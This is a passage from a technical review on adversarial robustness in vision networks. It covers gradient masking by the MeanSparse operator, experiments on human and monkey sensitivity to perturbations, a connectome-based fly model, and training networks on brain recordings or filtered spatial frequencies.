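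At first, the operator seemed to improve robustness. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 1.0 point for one leading network and by 1.6 points for another. On ImageNet, Amini and colleagues reported a record 59.64%, up from 59.56% for an unmodified Swin-L, a large vision transformer. The two records may come from different networks, so the 0.08-point difference doesn't isolate the operator's effect.

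Inside the band, the output is constant and the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this with BPDA, which uses a smoother function in the backward pass. RobustBench lists the results of such attacks on CIFAR-10 and, in a separate table, on CIFAR-100. A copy of its documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, includes figures for ImageNet and for ℓ2 attacks.

| Network and test | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
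|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 84.97% | – | 84.33% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 59.56% | – | 58.92% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 58.48% | – | 58.22% |

All six networks are less robust with MeanSparse than without it. Most of the differences are small. For ConvNeXt-L on ImageNet, the gap is 13 of the 5,000 images in the benchmark's standard test. RaWideResNet-70-16, however, loses more than two points. One possible reason for the losses is that the operator's output jumps at each edge of the band. In the example above, moving a feature from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the output from 0.40 to 0.51, so a shift of 0.02 becomes a shift of 0.11.

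MeanSparse's false gain was easy to miss because it was small. k-WTA produced wildly fluctuating losses and the saturated networks had gradients full of zeros, but MeanSparse blocked only part of the gradient in networks that were truly robust, and AutoAttack still succeeded on most of the images it should have. AutoAttack's gradient-free component did not expose the problem either, probably because it is much weaker than a gradient attack against adversarially trained networks.

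MeanSparse still ranks high because it is added to adversarially trained networks that are among the best available, so its rank is not evidence that sparsity helps. It is second on both CIFAR leaderboards for ℓ∞ attacks, directly behind the same network without the operator. On ImageNet, the Swin-L version is third and the ConvNeXt-L version is sixth. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still used the ConvNeXt-L version as a baseline in June 2026, with a shortened AutoAttack that took 40 steps instead of 100 and left out the FAB attack.

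### Replacing adversarial training or adding to it

Sparsity and saturation failed as replacements for adversarial training. The rebuilt saturated networks kept at most 8.4% accuracy, and the ordinarily trained k-WTA network kept none. MeanSparse slightly lowered the accuracy of the network it was added to.

The k-WTA network that scored 0.16% also had adversarial training, so the order in which one combines sparsity and adversarial training seems to matter. k-WTA was in place during training and interfered with the attack used to train the network. MeanSparse was added after the weights had been learned with usable gradients. In principle, one could train a k-WTA network against the averaged attack instead of ordinary PGD. Two million evaluations per image are too many for training, but a version with far fewer samples might show whether sparse activity can support robustness once the training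 attack works. None of the retests tried this.

MeanSparse doesn't settle that question. It was designed to keep clean accuracy nearly intact (the losses are around a tenth of a point), so it removes only variation that the network hardly uses. A much wider band would test sparsity more strongly, but the test would need a control that loses the same amount of clean accuracy in another way.

These cases also help explain why so few brain-inspired models appear on the main RobustBench leaderboard. According to the rules that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, RobustBench accepts only defences with generally nonzero gradients, a deterministic forward pass and no optimisation loop. The first rule would exclude the saturated networks, the second VOneNet and EVNet, and the third LCA. k-WTA satisfies all three, since its gradients are neither zero nor random, but those gradients were useless to an attacker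 until someone averaged over the jumps.

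## Brain recordings as a training target and as a test of the premise

Copying the visual system makes sense as a defence only if the visual system resists adversarial perturbations. People easily recognise the altered images that fool a network, but attackers compute those images from the network's gradients, and nobody can compute gradients through a brain. The sparse model that Springer and colleagues tested also withstood perturbations made for other networks, but it failed against perturbations made for it. People's accuracy on images made to fool networks is therefore only an upper bound on their robustness. To get closer to a direct attack, researchers have built perturbations that fool many networks at once, fitted a model to a monkey's neurons, and simulated a fly's visual system from a map of its wiring.

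### People who see an image for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, optimised each perturbation against ten CNNs at once, since a perturbation that fools all ten is more likely to fool a network it wasn't optimised against. They also added a layer that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does. Their ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, eight times what is usual for ImageNet. The changes were visible, but a person with enough time still saw the original object.

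The 38 participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each image appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of black-and-white patterns that interrupted further processing. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned some perturbations upside down before adding them, which preserved their strength and texture but meant they no longer lined up with the picture. Two networks not used to design the attack changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of the images with flipped perturbations, while the upright perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89%.

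People were also less accurate with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. This was true for 22 of the 35 people who classified cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and group sizes, and an increase in the error rate of 4 to 9 percentage points.

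In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, a participant sorting cats from dogs might see an aeroplane with a perturbation of 40/255 towards "dog". Participants in all three groups chose the targeted class more often than chance. They would have guessed evenly if the perturbations had only spoiled the picture, so something in the perturbations looked slightly like the target.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback and sideways connections in the brain, which need time to act, may protect people who look at an image for longer. They also acknowledge that these people may still be vulnerable, but to perturbations that an attacker can't find using networks without such connections.

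### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and reduced the ℓ∞ budget to between 2/255 and 16/255, which includes the standard budgets. In their most informative experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, one perturbed towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". Sometimes they were asked which image looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner version can't explain answers that change with the question.

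At a perturbation budget of 2/255, people's choices matched the networks' prediction on 52% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The choices of a network that the attack had not used matched the prediction on 85.3%. Human agreement rose with the budget and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across budgets.

This effect is real but very weak, and it is not misclassification. People asked to classify a single altered image made few errors even at 16/255. They are therefore far more robust than an ordinary network to perturbations made for networks, although they are not completely insensitive to them.

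The experiments also provide evidence on whether anatomy explains the overlap. Participants found perturbations from a vision transformer more convincing than those from a CNN, although the transformer's long-range operations resemble the visual cortex less. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks share a sensitivity to the statistics of natural images, which they could have learned despite having quite different architectures.

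Other evidence of agreement between people and networks is more disputed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate the label a network gives to an adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and variable, and that it fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Many of the images in these studies were synthetic patterns or visibly altered pictures, so the results don't settle how people respond to small perturbations.

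### Attacks on single sites in a monkey's brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, aimed adversarial attacks at neurons instead of behaviour. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of a macaque. IT is the last stage of the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that starts at V1 and supports object recognition. At each site, an implanted electrode picked up the activity of nearby neurons.

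To replace the missing gradients, Guo and colleagues started with an adversarially trained ResNet50 and gave it one output for each recording site. They used PGD on this model to find perturbations that should change a site's response as much as possible, then showed the monkey the clean and altered images for 100 milliseconds each. They trained the model on the responses and used the improved model for the next day's attack, repeating this over six days. For the smallest perturbations, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

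For each site i, they measured the sensitivity

sᵢ(ε) = average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)| ] / σᵢ

where rᵢ is the site's response and σᵢ is how much that response normally varies between clean images. Dividing by σᵢ allows a comparison between spikes per second and the arbitrary units of an artificial network.

The monkey's IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units in two networks adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3. The comparison favours the monkey, because the attack on its neurons used an approximate model of IT, whereas the attacks on the networks used exact gradients and took the best of 100 runs. A better model could only raise the sensitivity measured in the monkey.

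On a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 0.7 of a brightness level. In a separate test, people detected such changes 51% of the time, where chance was 50%. When perturbations averaged 4.0 in size, or about 2.6 levels per value, an image from a site's least preferred category produced as strong a response as its favourite category normally did. At a size of 10, the response averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the favourite category. The altered images usually didn't look like members of that category.

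### From one neuron to a decision

These results don't show that the monkey would have misidentified anything, because it only had to keep its eyes still. Each perturbation also targeted a single site, while recognising an object presumably draws on many neurons.

A simple calculation shows how much pooling could matter. Suppose that a decision depends on the average of n neurons that all signal the same object, and that a perturbation of size ε can shift any one of them by up to εG. Here gᵢ is the gradient of neuron i and G is its length. The largest shift an attacker can cause in the average is

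(ε / n) · ‖Σᵢ gᵢ‖₂

If the gradients are at right angles, this equals εG/√n, so with 100 neurons the average moves only a tenth as far as a single neuron can. If the gradients all point the same way, pooling gives no protection. Guo and colleagues attacked the sites separately, so their sensitivities don't show which case is more accurate.

They offer two explanations for why vision seems robust even though the neurons are fragile. The first is that the population of neurons in IT, or a later brain area, corrects the errors. The second is that primate recognition is less robust than people assume. Deciding between these explanations would require running the same day-by-day attack on behaviour, with the model learning from an animal's or a person's mistakes.

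Even without that experiment, the finding undermines one version of the biological argument. If individual IT neurons are no more robust than units in adversarially trained networks, a network that copied their responses perfectly would not obviously improve on those networks. Any extra protection would have to come from how the brain combines those responses.

### A simulated fly and an illusion that fools real ones

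An attacker can compute gradients through a simulated nervous system. FlyNet is a model of the fruit fly's early visual system based on its connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses between them. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The map fixes which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, leaving only 734 parameters to learn by training on motion in video.

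Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, added a small classifier that uses the model's motion-detecting cells to predict whether an approaching object will hit the observer. They attacked the pattern painted on the object rather than the pixels, so that the perturbation moved and grew with the object. Their perturbation budgets apply to a transformed version of that pattern and are not comparable with the usual image budgets.

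As controls, they used two networks with the same dynamics and input but without the detailed wiring. One learned 7.5 million connections, and the other was a pruned version with the same number of connections as FlyNet. They also tested RAFT, a standard network for estimating motion. The scores in the table are average accuracies over a range of budgets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | PGD, ℓ2 | PGD, ℓ∞ |
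|---|---|---|
| FlyNet, wiring from the connectome | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Same dynamics, learned connections | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Same dynamics, learned connections, pruned | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| RAFT, 12 rounds of refinement | 0.77 | 0.79 |

FlyNet was the least robust of the three fly-like networks under every adversarial attack. All three did well on noise, flicker and fog, scoring at least 0.87, probably in part because they average their input over time. The fly's wiring therefore seems to add no robustness of its own, although the comparison is imperfect because the pruned network has about 1.5 million trainable parameters and Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each network.

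The study also connects an adversarial failure to a mistake that real flies make. Flies are thought to detect motion by comparing the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. For an approaching object, Garcia-Duran and colleagues summarise this as

g = average of [ C_in(t − τ) · C_out(t) − C_out(t − τ) · C_in(t) ]

C is brightness relative to the average, "in" and "out" are neighbouring points, with "in" nearer the centre of view, and τ is a short delay. If a dark edge moves outwards, C might be −0.5 at the inner point and then −0.5 at the outer one. The first product is then +0.25, which signals expansion. If the contrast flips between the two moments, the outer value is +0.5 and the product is −0.25, which signals contraction. This is the reverse-phi illusion, and real flies turn the wrong way when they see it.

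Adversarial patterns also pushed g down towards its value under the illusion. Garcia-Duran and colleagues then optimised a pattern to minimise g without using the network. The estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3, whereas a pattern that maximised g left it above 0.8. Attacking the model thus revealed a weakness that also exists in the animal. Nobody has yet shown the adversarial patterns to flies, which would be the direct test.

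### Training a network to match recordings

Ordinary networks fail on perturbations that people tolerate, so there is still some reason to imitate the brain. One can train a network to reproduce the visual system's recorded activity, rather than building in its known features, and let training find whatever is useful. This also tests whether matching the brain causes robustness more directly than correlating networks' similarity to V1 with their robustness.

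Three earlier projects did this with animal recordings. Li, Brendel and colleagues used mouse V1 in *Learning from Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019). Safarani, Nix and colleagues used monkey V1 in *Towards Robust Vision by Multi-task Learning on Monkey Visual Cortex* (2021), training one network to classify images and predict neural responses at the same time. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) aligned a network with recordings from monkey IT, which is further up the ventral stream. All three reported gains in robustness, but Safarani and colleagues measured theirs on common corruptions, not adversarial attacks. When Machiraju and colleagues retested the network trained on mouse V1, it did much worse than adversarially trained networks at standard perturbation budgets.

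Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, ran a more systematic test with seven areas of the human brain. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The main participant had viewed 9,841 different photographs, too few to train a good classifier. Shao and colleagues therefore first trained a ResNet18 to predict each area's response to a photograph, then used its predictions as training targets for other images.

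A second ResNet18 learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 50 classes while matching these targets. Its loss for an image x with label y was

classification loss(x, y) + α · ‖n(x) − g(x)‖²

where g(x) is the predicted brain response, n(x) is the output of an extra layer attached to the network's last features, and α sets the weight of the match. Shao and colleagues removed the extra layer before the attack, so it could not interfere with the gradients.

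Networks guided by later areas of the visual pathway were more robust. Those guided by V1 and V2 gained least, the one guided by V4 gained more, and those guided by three later areas (LO, VO and PHC) gained still more. The network guided by TO, an area at the side of the brain that also responds to motion, gained most. The order was the same under PGD, FGSM, AutoAttack and two ℓ2 attacks. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, but the order was the same.

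### What the shuffled and random targets rule out

Shao and colleagues trained three controls besides an ordinary network. One learned to match the output of a predictor with random weights. The other two learned to match real predictions of V1 or TO activity, but paired with the wrong photographs. All three were about as easy to fool as the ordinary network. Neither an extra training task nor targets with the statistics of brain activity are therefore enough to make a network more robust, and the targets have to contain information about the image.

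Another control used weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to make networks respond more smoothly to small changes. At similar smoothness, the brain-guided networks better resisted perturbations transferred from an ordinary network, and those guided by the later areas relied more on shape.

None of these controls gives the network a target that is correct and informative but unrelated to the brain, such as the output of a predictor trained on descriptions of the same photographs. Without that control, the experiment can't separate the benefit of brain activity from the benefit of learning a second, richer description of each image.

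The order of the areas is also hard to interpret. As Shao and colleagues point out, TO may rank first partly because it had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor. They scored accuracy under attack as a share of each network's clean accuracy, which hides any loss on clean images, and did not include an adversarially trained network. The results support a gain over ordinary training, but don't show that brain recordings are better training data than adversarial examples.

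### The low-frequency explanation

These gains may have a simpler explanation. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* that networks trained on brain data become more robust partly because they inherit a bias towards low spatial frequencies. These frequencies carry an image's broad shapes rather than its fine detail. If this bias explained all of the gains, blurring images might make the recordings unnecessary.

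Several results suggested that networks become more robust when they rely less on fine detail. Li and colleagues found that brain-aligned networks relied more on low frequencies, and that putting a fixed blurring layer in front of an ordinary network also made it more robust. Training on foveated images, which are blurred in the periphery, had helped too. Kong and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have fewer units tuned to the finest stripes, which is consistent with this explanation.

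Researchers have also proposed a different band, the "human channel", which is the narrow range of middle frequencies that people seem to mainly use to recognise objects. A moderate blur leaves part of this range intact, so effects attributed to low frequencies may come from the middle ones.

Shao, Ren and colleagues tested both ideas in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (May 2026). They first analysed the frequencies in perturbations that fooled the 2024 brain-guided networks at 4/255. An efficient attack concentrates the perturbation at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive, so the perturbation's spectrum shows which frequencies the network relies on.

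At first, both ideas looked right. Across the networks, the rank correlation between robustness gains and reliance on the human channel (28 to 56 light–dark cycles across the image) was 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 for reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for reliance on the finest detail, above 56 cycles.

### Changing the frequencies directly

Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on chosen frequencies, without any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training photographs, they kept the chosen band intact and scrambled the phase of all other frequencies. Phase determines where the light and dark stripes fall, so scrambling it destroys shapes but preserves the energy at each frequency. The test photographs were not scrambled. The table compares these networks with an ordinarily trained ResNet18 under PGD attacks at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

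| Frequencies with intact structure in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel only | Lower |
| Low frequencies (three versions) | Equal or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, lowest frequencies in others | Lower |
| All except the human channel | Lower |
| All except the lowest frequencies | Lower still |

The near-perfect correlation for the human channel was therefore misleading. Pushing a network to rely on that band made it easier to fool, and a stronger push did more harm. The filter's stated settings centre it at about 23 cycles per image, just below the band in the correlation analysis, which weakens the test slightly. But the trained networks did rely more on the intended band, so the manipulation seems to have worked.

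Low frequencies did somewhat better. Shao and colleagues trained two more networks with nearly the same procedure as the brain-guided ones. The first kept only the lowest frequencies in the altered images. Its reliance on low frequencies rose about twice as much as in the brain-guided networks, but it was no more robust than any of them. The second kept the frequencies that survive a mixture of weak and strong blurs. Its reliance rose up to four times as much, and it became as robust as the network guided by LO.

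If low frequencies were the main cause, a shift that large should have produced a larger gain than brain guidance did. Brain data therefore does more than make networks rely on low frequencies, at least for the most robust networks. But Shao and colleagues call the gain from low frequencies modest, which understates the second network's result. In the 2024 experiments, LO guidance worked better than guidance from V1, V2 or V4. Training without any recordings can thus match or beat guidance from four of the seven brain areas, and only VO, PHC and TO do better.

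Blurring the training photographs was less effective than phase scrambling, and none of the networks Shao and colleagues trained this way was more robust than the ordinary one. Blurring removes fine detail from some images but doesn't discourage the network from using it in the others. This finding doesn't directly contradict the 2023 result, where the blurring layer also processed the test images. Such a layer changes the attacker's gradients as well as what the network learns, so part of the 2023 gain could come from a weaker attack.

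Shao and colleagues think the explanation lies in how a network arranges images relative to one another. They compared the distances between a network's representations of 1,000 photographs with the distances between the corresponding brain responses. Brain guidance brought the two sets of distances closer to each other, but frequency training hardly did. They also report that imposing only the coarse features of the human arrangement on a network qualitatively reproduces the robustness benefit. If so, the fine detail of the recordings may be unnecessary, and a similar coarse arrangement built from people's similarity judgements or from word meanings might work as well.
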